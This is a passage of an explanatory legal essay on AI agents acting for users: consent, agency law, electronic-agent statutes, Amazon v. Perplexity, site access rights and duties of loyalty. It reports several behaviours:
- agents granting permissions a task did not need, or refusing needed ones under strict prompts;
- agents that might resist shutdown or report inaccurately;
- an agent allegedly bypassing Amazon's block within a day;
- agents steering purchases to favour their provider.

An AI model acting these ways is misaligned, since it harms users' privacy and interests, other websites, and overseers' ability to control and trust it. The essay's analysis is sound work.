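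An assistant told to book a flight could therefore accept the airline's terms, since buying a ticket requires accepting them. Whether the assistant could also add insurance depends on what the assistant knew, such as whether old receipts show that the user usually buys it. A wish the user never expressed makes no difference, so the law is closer to Dougherty's evidential account of consent than to the mental account. Kolt adds that the assistant sometimes has a duty to ask when an instruction is unclear.

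Dougherty and Ichikawa think a person can withdraw consent before the other party notices, but under the Restatement a revocation takes effect only once the agent has notice of it. If the assistant buys a ticket before she sees the message "stop", the purchase still binds the user.

Apparent authority depends on what the seller reasonably believes. Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025) explains that this belief must trace back to something the principal said or did, so an assistant cannot create apparent authority just by claiming to have it. Suppose the user had told her travel agency, "My assistant handles my bookings", but had privately told the assistant not to buy insurance. If the assistant bought it anyway, the purchase would bind the user, because the agency could reasonably believe that the assistant was allowed to buy it.

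The law protects the seller first, but the user can still try to recover the premium from the assistant, who breached a duty to stay within the actual authority she had given.

Ratification means approving an unauthorized act afterwards, and the law then treats the act as if it had been authorized from the start. In *Ratification*, DeMott, the law professor who led the drafting of the third Restatement, calls the doctrine useful in practice but "somewhat ragged" in theory. The Ninth Circuit, an American appeals court, has a model jury instruction, also titled *Ratification*, that requires "a conscious and affirmative decision" by someone who knows all the relevant events.

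If the Lisbon user reads her confirmation, sees the insurance and later claims on it for a lost suitcase, she has probably ratified the purchase. She has not ratified it if she never opens the confirmation. Ratification requires her to understand more than the other two grounds do, so it is the closest of the three to what Faden and Beauchamp call autonomous authorization. It also depends on honest reporting. If the assistant tells her only that "the trip is booked for 870 euros" and she replies "great, thanks", she has not approved the insurance, because she has not heard about it.

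### Why software can bind her more widely

Agency law does not apply directly to an AI agent. Kleinberger (2011), an agency-law textbook, rules out computer programs as agents even when they serve as intermediaries. Software cannot owe the user a duty to stay within its authority, and it has no money to repay her when it buys something she did not want.

Even ratification is hard to apply to software. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third, Agency* describes a case about an unlawful text message in which the court held that companies could not ratify the act of a sender that was not their agent. If software is never an agent, a strict court might conclude that users cannot ratify what it does.

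American legislators instead treat software as a tool. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to one without a person reviewing it. The official comments call such an agent a tool and say that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results, because the tool has no will of its own. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted the Act.

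Section 14 of the Act sets the rule for contracts. As enacted in the West Virginia Legislature's *Automated transaction*, it has three parts:

1. Two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what they did or reviewed the terms.
2. An electronic agent and an individual can also form a contract.
3. Other law determines the terms of the contract.

In the drafters' 1999 example, a human customer chose and ordered a book from an online bookshop, whose computer confirmed the sale. When the Lisbon agent buys from an airline's website, both sides are automated, so the first rule applies.

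Under Section 14, a buyer can't escape a purchase just because no human looked at it, but can still raise other objections. The Act's preface says that other law decides whether an electronic record is attributable to a particular person. It also says that the actions of electronic agents "will bind the user of the machine", so a seller and a buyer could each quote the preface in support.

The difference between an assistant and an instrument matters most when the mistake is large. Suppose the agent misreads a message about a sabbatical and emails a Lisbon landlord to accept a year's lease in the user's name. If a human travel assistant had sent the email, the landlord would have to point to something the user had said or done that made the assistant appear to have authority. If a court treats the software as an instrument, the email counts as the user's own, as though she had typed it. To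 get out of the lease, she would have to rely on other rules, such as those on mistakes.

There is a good argument for this result. The user chose the agent and benefits from it, while the landlord can't see her instructions. If she could disown any contract her agent made, she could keep only the bargains she liked and blame the software for the rest.

But the tool theory rests on the drafters' explicit assumption that an electronic agent can act only within its preset programming. Someone who uses such a program can at least find out what it will do. Kolt argues that the old description of software as merely responding to its programming no longer fits AI agents. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws foresaw the problem. It noted in a comment that software might one day act "autonomously, and not just automatically" and that courts could then interpret the definition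 of "electronic agent" accordingly, but it did not explain what courts should change.

### A ruling about access, not contracts

In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit observed in *Amazon v. Perplexity* that there was "little to no existing caselaw" on how to assign responsibility for AI agents. The case concerned Comet, Perplexity's browser, whose assistant shops on Amazon for users. Amazon had won a preliminary injunction against Perplexity under a federal law against unauthorized access to computers.

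*Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) reports that the appeals court lifted the injunction because the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers. The assistant was "a tool, not a person" under the statute. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place in September.

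The judges limited this decision to computer access on the facts before them, so it does not settle who is bound by contracts an agent makes. They did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, such as for torts, and they noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users.

Still, the reasoning shows that the tool theory places responsibility on the user, because if the provider did not perform the act, the user did. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks what this means for users, who might themselves face claims from Amazon. He also expects courts to look more closely at how much the provider helps. If the provider helps enough, it could become the one who acted, though nobody has yet established how much help is enough.

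### The European mandate

European lawyers start from the same premise, that software has no legal personality, but they can reach a narrower result. Rida (2025) argues in *When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who’s Consenting?* that an agent's acceptance binds the user only if it falls within its mandate, the authority she has granted. The seller must also follow the rules for online contracts, which include providing information beforehand and a chance to review and correct the order. An act outside the mandate generally does not bind her unless the seller can rely on apparent authority.

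The European Union's updated digital identity rules, eIDAS 2, could let businesses see an agent's mandate. They provide for a digital wallet that holds attestations, which are electronic statements that a business can verify. An attestation might record that a particular agent may spend up to 100 euros for a particular person. For the Lisbon trip, it could cover "flights to Lisbon, up to 900 euros, until Friday". An airline that checked it would see that insurance was not included, and a landlord would find nothing about leases. A signed mandate of the kind used for agent payments could serve the same purpose elsewhere, because a seller who can read a limit can't reasonably believe that the agent is free to exceed it.

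When Rida wrote in December 2025, the EU was still introducing the system. Her article is also one lawyer's reading of European law and cites no court that has applied it to an AI agent. Without an attestation, much depends on how broadly courts interpret apparent authority. A seller that sees a familiar account and a valid card will usually assume that the customer is buying for herself. Mondaq's *AI Agents Are Starting to Act Inside the Transaction* notes that online shops have long treated a logged-in purchase as authorized because the account and the person were closely linked.

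A court can consistently treat the agent as a means of expressing the user's will and hold that it exceeded its mandate, because software does not have to be a person for a court to ask what its user authorized. The court could borrow agency law's rules on scope and leave out the duties that software cannot perform. Whether the lease binds the Lisbon user is therefore a choice about who should bear the risk, which is not decided by the fact that her agent is not a person.

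### Remedies made for people

A principal who has lost money through a human agent can cut the agent's pay, watch her more closely or sue her. Kolt sorts such remedies into incentives, monitoring and enforcement, and argues that all three may fail when an AI agent is opaque and fast.

Incentives fail because a bonus or a fine does not motivate software. Monitoring has always been incomplete, partly because people hire agents for skills they lack themselves. AI agents are harder to monitor because they act faster than anyone can follow and make choices that are difficult to interpret. A human agent must also tell the principal the important facts she knows. Kolt doubts that this duty carries over easily to AI agents, because researchers still cannot reliably establish what an AI agent "knows" or whether it reports it accurately. Monitoring also only finds problems, so something else has to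 prevent or correct them.

The usual last resort is to end the relationship with the agent. Kolt warns that this may be costly if a business depends on the agent, or difficult if the agent can resist being shut down. If agents were designed to value their freedom so that the threat of losing it would deter them, they would also have a reason to resist shutdown. The Lisbon user can easily stop using her agent, but that does not cancel the insurance.

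The argument is more convincing for tasks whose results are hard to check. Kolt's main example is a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website. If the money comes in, she may not know whether the agent earned it through good judgment or by misleading customers. A plane ticket is much easier to check. The difficulties with incentives and punishment arise from applying them to the software. A provider cares about money, so a court could still fine it or order it to pay damages.

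### When the agent clicks "I agree"

Contract law has never required people to read what they accept. Section 14 goes further by allowing a contract to exist even if no human knew there was anything to read. Under Faden and Beauchamp's distinction, the agreement can be legally effective even though nobody has autonomously authorized its terms.

Some consent rules depend on what a person had a chance to notice. The British law firm Cripps' *Artificial acceptance* (2026) explains that an online seller's terms bind a buyer only if the seller does enough to bring them to her attention before the contract is formed. The *Berkson* questions that Elvy favours also ask whether a website made its terms obvious and highlighted the surprising ones. If only an agent visits the page, it is unclear whose attention counts.

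When an agent processes a page containing a seller's terms, a court could treat the user as having notice of them, much as the law generally treats a principal as knowing what a human agent learns. The user would then be legally treated as having read all the terms, even though she knew none of them. A court could instead require that a human be shown the terms. That would protect the user, but it would interrupt nearly every purchase, and she would probably click through the terms anyway.

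A better test might be whether someone who gave this instruction would expect the term. The Lisbon user should expect a fee for changing her flight, but she would not expect a clause that lets the airline sell her travel history, and her agent's click is weak evidence that she accepted it. This test would also help courts when assent is spread across the original instruction, the user's settings, the agent's actions and the payment, as Mondaq's *Contracting by Agent* describes. Courts could start with the instruction, because it is the only part the user certainly wrote.

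Rida argues that the law should continue to judge consumers by a human standard when software helps them make a contract. They can still challenge the contract for mistake, fraud or duress, and the seller should not be able to demand more expertise from them because they had that help. That seems right, at least while consumers cannot easily check what the software detected.

Consent to the use of personal data is harder to delegate than a purchase. A contract can bind someone because it reasonably appeared to the seller that she had agreed, but the GDPR requires a specific and informed indication of what the person herself wants. Telling an agent to book a flight does not indicate a wish to be tracked by advertisers. A single click by the agent might therefore bind her to the fare without being valid consent to tracking.

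Under the Restatement, people cannot delegate some acts, and lawmakers could put consent to risky uses of data in that category. They would have less reason to stop an agent from refusing consent. A user whose agent wrongly rejects tracking may lose a discount or a feature, but she can usually get it by changing the setting, whereas wrongly accepting tracking may release data that she can't get back.

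### Permissions the task did not need

Agents also press "allow" when apps request permissions on users' phones. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) reports experiments from August of that year that tested whether agents grant only the permissions a task requires. The researchers gave four AI models 67 ordinary tasks in five Android apps, such as setting an alarm or looking up a contact. At the third step of each task, a permission request from an app appeared.

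Each model did every task four times, with a different request each time. One request was for something the task needed, such as notifications for an alarm. The other three ranged from a minor convenience to a serious privacy risk, such as microphone access to let the user stop the alarm by voice. The researchers expected an agent to refuse these three or refer them to the user. Three outside experts largely agreed with that classification, though they disputed whether looking up a contact requires access to the phone.

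The researchers then repeated the test with two added instructions. A short one told the agent to ask itself whether the task actually required the permission. A stricter one took it through the decision step by step and told it to deny anything "not strictly necessary". The table shows how often each model granted the request:

| Model | Unneeded: no added instruction | Unneeded: short | Unneeded: strict | Needed: no added instruction | Needed: short | Needed: strict |
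|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 69.2% | 22.7% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 94.0% | 31.8% |
| Qwen | 56.1% | 18.2% | 1.5% | 95.5% | 92.6% | 52.9% |
| Doubao | 26.8% | 15.7% | 0.5% | 74.2% | 68.2% | 27.9% |
| GPT | 25.6% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 67.6% | 34.9% | 16.2% |

The short instruction helped every model. It led Gemini and Qwen to refuse few of the permissions they needed, but it halved GPT's rate of legitimate grants. The strict instruction stopped nearly all the unneeded grants, but the agents then refused most of the necessary ones too. An agent that refuses notifications for an alarm protects the user's privacy but lets her oversleep. The words "strictly necessary" may explain some of these refusals, since an agent can set an alarm without notifications even though the user will not hear it.

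Other tests suggest that the agents were not judging the reasons they were given. In one, the calendar app asked for the user's contacts to share playlists, an odd reason for a calendar app. The agents granted this request in 6 of 41 trials during a music task, but in 43 of 56 trials when the identical window appeared during a calendar task. They seem to have trusted a request more when it came from the app they were already using.

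The windows were artificial and the study covered only five apps. The models included GPT-5, which OpenAI has since replaced, so newer agents may do better. People also approve things they should not, as Yan's participants did, but they have at least seen the request. A user whose agent presses "allow" may never learn that there was a request.

Under agency law, a human assistant told to set an alarm would have no actual authority to give the alarm app access to the microphone, because the task does not require it. The app's developer, however, sees only that someone pressed "allow" on the user's phone. If the law treats an AI agent as the user's instrument, the agent's press counts as hers, and the app keeps its access until she finds the setting and turns it off. If the agent allows access to her contacts, the app also gets the names and numbers of people who gave the agent no instructions.

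## Can a user authorize actions that affect other people?

When an agent gives an app the user's contacts, it shares information that also belongs to other people. The user's consent can't authorize this, because nobody can give a permission they don't hold. Similarly, a tenant can let a friend into her own flat but not into her neighbour's, however freely and knowingly she agrees to it.

On the Lisbon trip, the agent searched letters from friends, sent a note to the conference host and bought a ticket on an airline's website. The friends, the host and the airline had not agreed to deal with an agent. The user did not need permission from all of them, since people write to each other and enter shops every day without asking first. But some of them may have their own claims against what the agent did, and her consent does not remove those claims.

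### Letters that other people wrote

A friend who emailed the user about her own divorce meant the email for the user and probably expected it to stay private, so she may object if an agent reads it.

The friend's objection may be weak, because secretaries have long opened other people's mail and anyone who writes to a busy colleague should expect it. But a secretary does not normally copy the letters to another company. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026) quotes an opinion in which the Ninth Circuit explains that the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. An assistant that worked this way in a mailbox would send the provider any letter open on the screen.

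The EU's GDPR treats the user and the provider differently. It exempts purely personal or household activities, so the user can sort her friends' letters as she likes, but it does not exempt a company that supplies the means of doing so. The provider needs its own legal ground for processing the friends' data, and the user's consent does not count as theirs.

Asking every correspondent for permission would be impractical, so fair treatment has to come mainly from limits on what happens to their data after the agent reads it. *Delegation Rights* defends users' right to use agents but denies protection to any agent that exposes other people's data outside the authorized task. By that standard, the agent may search the mailbox for the conference date, but it may not mention the divorce to the host. It also should not store details of the divorce for later tasks, and the provider should not train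 a model on them. These limits protect the friend even if she never learns that an agent read her letter.

### People the agent deals with

The conference host gave out her address so that participants could write to her, so the agent needs no further permission to send her an arrival time. But she has a claim not to be misled about whom she is dealing with. If she replies that she will be late because of a hospital appointment, she thinks she is confiding in a colleague, and she might have written something else had she known that software would store her reply. The agent should also use her reply and her phone number only for this trip.

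An email doesn't need to disclose that an agent wrote it if the user reads it before it goes out. The user has made it their own, as a boss does when she signs a letter her secretary drafted. The case for disclosure is strongest when no person has seen the message, or when the agent will handle the reply alone. A line such as "my AI assistant is arranging my travel" would be enough. Some recipients would then respond less warmly or not at all. The user may dislike that, but it shows that the information matters to the recipients.

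Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, want agents to identify themselves and their users to the websites they enter. Where a person could have visited anonymously, the agent would only have to show that somebody had authorized it. The same approach could work in private dealings, so that someone asking landlords about rents could have her agent reveal that it is an agent without giving her name.

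An agent's disclosure that it is an AI does not mean that the people it affects have agreed to its actions. In March 2026, as Pattison and colleagues recount, an agent named TomWikiAssist began editing Wikipedia and writing new pages. Volunteers soon noticed, the agent identified itself as an AI, and Wikipedia banned it. Volunteers would have to check such an agent's work, and hundreds of these agents could overwhelm them. Whoever ran TomWikiAssist could give it permission to write, but had no right to the volunteers' time.

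In a negotiation, the user can authorize her agent to bargain hard, because she could do so herself, but not to make a fraudulent claim about a rival offer, which would be unlawful if she made it in person. It is less clear what she owes to someone with a much weaker agent, or none. Pattison and colleagues cite early evidence that the worse-equipped side predictably loses. The owner of a Lisbon guesthouse has no more reason to complain that her guest's agent is clever than that the guest hired a good lawyer, but she could fairly want to know what kind of agent she is negotiating with.

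### Amazon v. Perplexity

The host can do little more than complain, whereas a large website can block an agent or sue its provider. Amazon has done both in its dispute with Perplexity over Comet.

According to Retail Insight Network, Amazon traces the dispute to November 2024, when a Perplexity tool called "Buy with Pro" placed orders through Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. Amazon first detected Comet in August 2025. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon alleges that it put up a technical barrier on August 19 and that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got past it. Amazon also alleges that Comet kept shopping even after Amazon contacted Perplexity's chief executive twice in September.

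Amazon sued Perplexity on November 4, accusing it of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for a real person (Bloomberg Law, *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff*, 2025). It sued under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the California counterpart. Amazon argued that a trespass is just as unlawful when it involves "code rather than a lockpick" (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2025). Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to suppress a rival product that undermines its advertising and upselling (Jones Day, *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*, 2026).

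On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order while the case continues. She found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had accessed Amazon's systems without authorization after Amazon told it to stop. She barred Perplexity's agents from those systems and ordered the company to destroy the Amazon data they had obtained. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that, in her view, an agent's access may be unlawful when the site prohibits it, even with the user's permission.

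She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision about a company that accessed people's Facebook accounts with their permission and kept doing so after Facebook objected. The Ninth Circuit had compared the company to a man whose friend lends him the key to a safe-deposit box. If he arrives at the bank with a shotgun and the bank throws him out, having the key does not entitle him to return. He needs his friend's permission to open the box and the bank's permission to enter the building.

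Perplexity appealed, arguing that the only relevant access was "by users of the Comet browser, not by Perplexity" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The Ninth Circuit suspended the injunction before it took effect. Civil liberties groups then supported Perplexity in the ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) and the EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026). At the June hearing, one judge worried about the "unintended consequences" of upholding the order under a decades-old law, according to Riley's *9th Circ. Fears Unknowns In Amazon's Fight With Perplexity AI* (2026).

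On August 4, the court lifted the injunction. It concluded that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers, and McCarthy explains that the judges distinguished *Power Ventures* on the same ground. They also invoked lenity, the rule that courts read unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favour, because Amazon's interpretation might have exposed ordinary users to prosecution. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) reports that the judges also thought the injunction "would impair consumer choice".

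The ruling does not establish that a user's permission overrides a site's objection. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) points out that the court asked who accessed the site, not whether Perplexity had authorization. In the bank example, the judges decided that the owner of the box had come in person with an unusual key, but they did not decide whether the bank may turn her away because of it.

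Amazon asked for a rehearing on August 18, arguing that the decision weakened site owners' ability to set terms for "potentially destructive AI agents" (MLex, 2026). The court left its ruling in place on September 10, and Amazon turned to contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21 that also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. That is the latest reported step as of December 2026, and the case is pending in the district court.

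Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant, the evening before it filed the new complaint. Amazon objected that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse cannot see passwords. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too.

People who sent Muse to Amazon saw a message that unauthorized agents violate Amazon's Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon's case for excluding agents now relies partly on the same kind of click-through agreement that a provider uses to justify its agent's access. Few customers will have read the conditions, which matters if Amazon wants to hold a customer liable for breaking them, but less if it only wants to keep agents out. A shop can forbid dogs without getting each visitor to agree,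 and a customer who has seen the message knows the rule.

### A right to use an agent

Pattison and colleagues, including Kolt, think websites have too much power to refuse agents. They propose that anyone with a right to use a service should normally be able to use it through an authenticated agent, with a strong presumption against blocking. The agent would be exercising the user's right, not one of its own. They compare it to a person who makes medical decisions for a patient who can't, where turning that person away would block the patient's own authority. They also compare an agent to a browser, which is chosen by the user rather than the site.

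A site can forbid a customer to lend her account to a friend. Some argue that this doesn't mean it can forbid her to lend it to an agent, because the friend gets a benefit he might otherwise have paid for, while the agent would never have been a customer.

They would still let a site restrict agents if the restriction serves its stated aim, no milder measure would achieve that aim, and the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits. Legitimate aims include limiting server load, preventing fraud and protecting other people's privacy. A site could also keep agents out of a space meant for humans, such as a support group, though it would have to justify this exception. Protecting the site from competitors would not be a legitimate aim, and protecting advertising revenue probably would not be either, since people are already allowed to use ad blockers.

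*Delegation Rights* makes an economic argument for a similar right. In its model, a user, an agent provider and a platform each invest in making the agent work, and only afterwards bargain over the gains. They divide these by the Shapley value, which gives each party the average of what it adds across every order in which the three could join. Take a simplified case in which all three together produce a gain *S*, the user and the agent provider could produce *w* without the platform's cooperation, and no other pair or single party could produce anything. Then:

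- platform's share = (*S* − *w*)/3
- user's share = agent provider's share = *S*/3 + *w*/6

Suppose *S* is 12 million euros. If the platform can block the agent, *w* is zero and each party gets 4 million. A provider that must first spend 5 million to make its agent reliable will not invest, even though the total gain is more than twice the cost. Economists call this hold-up. If the law protects the user's choice and *w* rises to 9 million, the provider gets 5.5 million, which covers the investment.

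But the provider does not bear all the harm its agent might do to the platform or to other people, so an unconditional right would give it too little reason to invest in safety. The paper therefore prefers "certified delegation", under which a platform could not refuse an agent merely because it is automated, provided the agent met verifiable standards such as those for authorization, security, record-keeping and request rate. The platform could refuse agents that did not meet the standards. The paper's simulations illustrate this reasoning but do not estimate any real dispute. The paper also accepts that platform control may be better where the main risks are to infrastructure or other people's privacy.

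Comet, as Amazon describes it, would not meet the standards in either paper. Pattison and colleagues require transparency, which rules out an agent that conceals what it is, and *Delegation Rights* excludes agents that override access controls. Certification would put hobbyists who run agents at home at a disadvantage, since large providers can more easily afford to pass an audit.

### The website's case

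Both arguments start from what the user already has a right to do, and a site's owner can reply that she never had a right to do it through an agent. Permission to do something can be limited to certain ways of doing it. A theatre that sells someone a seat lets her watch the play but not film it. By Dougherty's principle, a message that forbids agents is very clear evidence that Amazon's permission does not cover them, and the user cannot widen that permission by authorizing someone to exceed it.

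Amazon's spokesperson told Bloomberg, as Constantin reports, that food delivery apps respect a restaurant's decision about whether to take part, and that shopping agents should do the same. This comparison is persuasive if Muse is a business that stands between the shop and its customers, but much less so if Muse is the customer's tool, as the Ninth Circuit regarded Comet for the purposes of computer access.

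Agents can also be expensive to serve. Platforms have told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering one user's query may generate 20 times the traffic of a human visitor. American courts have disagreed about when such a burden becomes a trespass. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a court stopped a program whose requests made up about 1.5% of eBay's daily traffic. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), California's highest court rejected a claim over mass emails because they had not damaged or impaired Intel's servers. A site could often deal with the load by charging agents or slowing them down.

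Security is harder, because a site has to act before it knows which agents are dangerous. Goldman, commenting on the appeal, thinks site owners need the power to block hostile visitors but expects them to claim more of it than they should.

Pattison and colleagues reply to the property argument that the law already protects screen readers and ad blockers, which also change how people use a site without its approval. They add that platforms present themselves as neutral marketplaces when this helps them avoid liability. These are good reasons for lawmakers to limit a site's right to refuse, at least when the site is as hard to avoid as Amazon, and the group openly seeks new laws. The access rules in the AI AGENT Act have a similar aim. But such a right would come from the legislature, since the user's permission is necessary for it but could not create it.

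### Acts that a person must perform herself

Some acts no longer serve their purpose when someone else performs them, even if the user is willing and nobody blocks the agent. An examination gives other people evidence of what a candidate can do. If her agent answers the questions, even perfect answers are evidence about the agent. Authorizing it makes her responsible for the answers but doesn't teach her the subject. An employer who relies on her certificate will be misled about her ability, and a more capable candidate may lose a place to her. An examiner could allow agents, but would then be testing how well people direct them.

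A vote gives each citizen a share in governing everyone else, so she may not sell it, or delegate it as freely as she does other decisions. Some countries let a voter who cannot reach the polls appoint a proxy, but they treat this as an exception, and Britain limits how many people one proxy may vote for. Such limits prevent one person from collecting many votes. If ten million people told agents built on the same model to vote as the agents judged best, that model would determine ten million votes, even if every person had agreed willingly. An agent could still help a voter compare the parties' programmes.

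Marriage by proxy shows the difference between delivering someone's decision and making it for them. A few legal systems let a proxy speak for an absent bride or groom. Catholic canon law allows this only if the mandate names the person the absent party will marry. If the absent party withdraws the mandate before the ceremony, the marriage is invalid even if the proxy doesn't know about the withdrawal. This rule fits Dougherty and Ichikawa's view of revocation better than it fits agency law. The proxy delivers consent that the absent party has already given and must still hold. An AI agent might deliver that consent too, if the law allowed it. But an instruction to "marry me to someone suitable" would leave the choice of spouse to the agent, and each spouse is promising the other that they made that choice themselves.

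Support groups also depend, though less formally, on people taking part themselves. Members offer one another the attention of someone who has been through the same thing. An agent could post a kind and useful reply in a user's name, with the user's full permission, but the recipient would still not be getting that attention.

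## Would a duty of loyalty on providers work better than consent?

An agent can stay within what its user authorized, wrong nobody else, and still serve her badly because its provider has interests of its own. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, describe a user who wants an item for under $500. Her agent finds it for $425 at one seller and $450 at another, and buys it at the higher price because the provider has a deal with that seller.

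The purchase was within her limit, so a signed mandate would have allowed it. A permission prompt showing the $450 price wouldn't have helped either, because she didn't know about the cheaper offer. But a human agent who did this would have breached the duty of loyalty, as a lawyer would by profiting at a client's expense. Several legal scholars and a US senator want providers to owe their users a similar duty, whatever the users have read or clicked.

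### What fiduciaries owe

A fiduciary, such as a lawyer or trustee, is a person or firm that owes someone a duty of loyalty because that person has entrusted their affairs to it. Fiduciaries usually also owe a duty of care, which requires the skill and diligence of a competent person in the same position, and a duty of confidentiality, which forbids them to disclose the other person's information or use it for their own ends. A fiduciary can breach one duty without breaching another. Riedl and Desai mention a shopping bot that paid $31.43 for a dozen eggs, including taxes and fees. That looks like a failure of care, whereas the $450 purchase was disloyal, however competently the agent made it.

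The law imposes these duties when the client can't spell out every step or easily judge the result, as with a lawyer. Riedl and Desai give the example of an agent sent to buy 100 widgets for $10,000. He finds them for $9,000, bills the buyer $10,000 and keeps the difference. The buyer gets her widgets at the price she expected, and nobody told the agent not to keep the difference, but the duty of loyalty forbids it.

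The duty also makes wrongdoing easier to prove. Cheong, Hua and colleagues explain in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that a disloyal agent may have to give up the profit as well as compensate the principal for any loss. A client who discovers a secret commission can therefore claim it without showing what a better deal would have been.

### From platforms to agents

In the 2010s, the law professor Jack Balkin proposed treating technology companies as "information fiduciaries". He argued that because they hold so much personal data, they should owe users duties like those a financial adviser owes clients. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog later argued that a duty of loyalty would work better than notice-and-consent, and Solove includes such a duty in his proposal for murky consent.

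In 2019, the legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen objected to a duty of loyalty to users because a company's directors already owe duties to its shareholders. A social network that makes money by tracking people and holding their attention can't put users first without giving up revenue that its shareholders expect.

But shareholders are entitled only to profits that the company can earn lawfully. If a statute forbids a company to exploit its users, directors who obey it do not betray the shareholders. According to *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), companies in health care and finance already owe duties to patients and clients that sometimes override those to shareholders. A company can therefore lawfully be loyal to its users, but it will still be tempted not to be, especially if it earns commissions from sellers rather than charging users a flat fee.

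Another difficulty with the original proposal, according to Cheong and colleagues, is that platforms serve many people with conflicting interests and users rarely give them a specific task. In *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* (April 2026), Marks argues that the proposal failed for reasons like these. In his view, fiduciary law has always required a defined purpose, real delegation and a vulnerability that comes from trust. Someone scrolling through a social network has not asked it to do anything in particular, but the Lisbon user has given her agent a task and access to her mail and payment card.

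Marks would have courts decide whether a duty exists by looking at how a company markets and designs its system, how the system presents itself to users, and how they rely on it. If an agent tells users it always finds the best fare, that statement could help create a duty owed by the company that deployed the agent. The duty would cover only what the agent undertook to do. A provider whose agent books flights would have to be loyal in choosing them, but it would not become the user's lawyer just because the agent accepted an airline's terms.

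Marks thinks courts can start recognizing a duty of loyalty now, because they have long recognized new fiduciary relationships case by case. Genasci Smith and colleagues expect providers to owe no such duty unless legislators or regulators impose it, since agency law requires the principal to control the agent's actions directly. That may be too pessimistic, because agency is only one kind of fiduciary relationship, and trustees owe loyalty to beneficiaries who do not control them. But a court can recognize the duty only after a user discovers that something went wrong and brings a case, and the buyer of the $450 item has no reason to suspect anything.

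### What providers promise now

Providers could also accept the duty voluntarily. *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026) reviewed the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026 and found that none of the providers accepted it, though none expressly denied being the user's agent. The terms shifted risk to users through accuracy warnings, disclaimers and limits on liability. More expensive plans generally offered more capacity but no additional duties to users.

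Greenwood considers this a business choice, because companies that sell software to law firms often do the opposite and agree to act as the firm's confidential agent. Without that agreement, a client could lose legal privilege over information the firm shares with the company. Greenwood suggests that AI agent providers could also promise specific duties, such as disclosing any seller's payment that influences a recommendation.

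The comparison is weaker for most consumers because, unlike law firms, they don't know what to ask for or read the contract. A provider would therefore win few customers by promising loyalty in its terms. A voluntary duty would help people who compare providers carefully, but it would leave everyone else relying on terms they have not read.

### The Stanford proposal

Genasci Smith and colleagues, writing for Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, want Congress to impose the duty on companies, because nobody could enforce it against software or collect a judgment from it. Their proposal covers both the developers that train the underlying models and the deployers that offer agents to users. These companies would have four obligations:

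1. They must disclose business relationships that could influence the agent's decisions, such as referral fees.
2. They must not let the agent steer users towards their own products or partners in ways that materially harm users' interests.
3. They may use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless she gives informed consent to another use.
4. They must get the user's affirmative consent before certain high-stakes actions, or in sensitive areas that a statute defines, such as financial services.

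The second obligation matters most for the $450 item, because a notice that "we may earn commissions from sellers" would satisfy the first without telling the user about the cheaper offer. Genasci Smith and colleagues accept that disclosure is not enough.

One of their examples is Amazon's "Buy for Me", an agent introduced in April 2025 that buys products from other shops without the customer leaving Amazon's app. In May 2026, Amazon made it part of Alexa for Shopping, which also uses the customer's shopping history. Amazon benefits when people stay in its app and when they buy from its advertisers, and it does not tell customers how the agent weighs Amazon's own products against others. This is evidence of a conflict of interest, but it doesn't show that the recommendations are bad. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a conflict has affected a recommendation, which is a good reason to regulate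 the conflict itself.

Applying the duty to both developers and deployers has some advantages. Cheong and colleagues point out that the company that trains a model, the one that runs it and the one that builds the agent all influence its behaviour, and a user may have no contract with most of them. If only the deployer owed a duty, nobody might be responsible for a model that its developer had trained to favour the developer's own products. But a developer may not know that a deployer takes commissions, so it would be fairer to hold each company responsible for the conflicts of interest it creates or could reasonably discover.

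The duty would apply only while an agent acts for a user, and only to the task she delegated. Genasci Smith and colleagues would start with already regulated sectors such as health care and finance, where a single disloyal decision could do the most damage. But a provider could also take a small hidden commission on every flight or hotel booking, and travellers like the Lisbon user might have to wait for protection.

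### The AI AGENT Act

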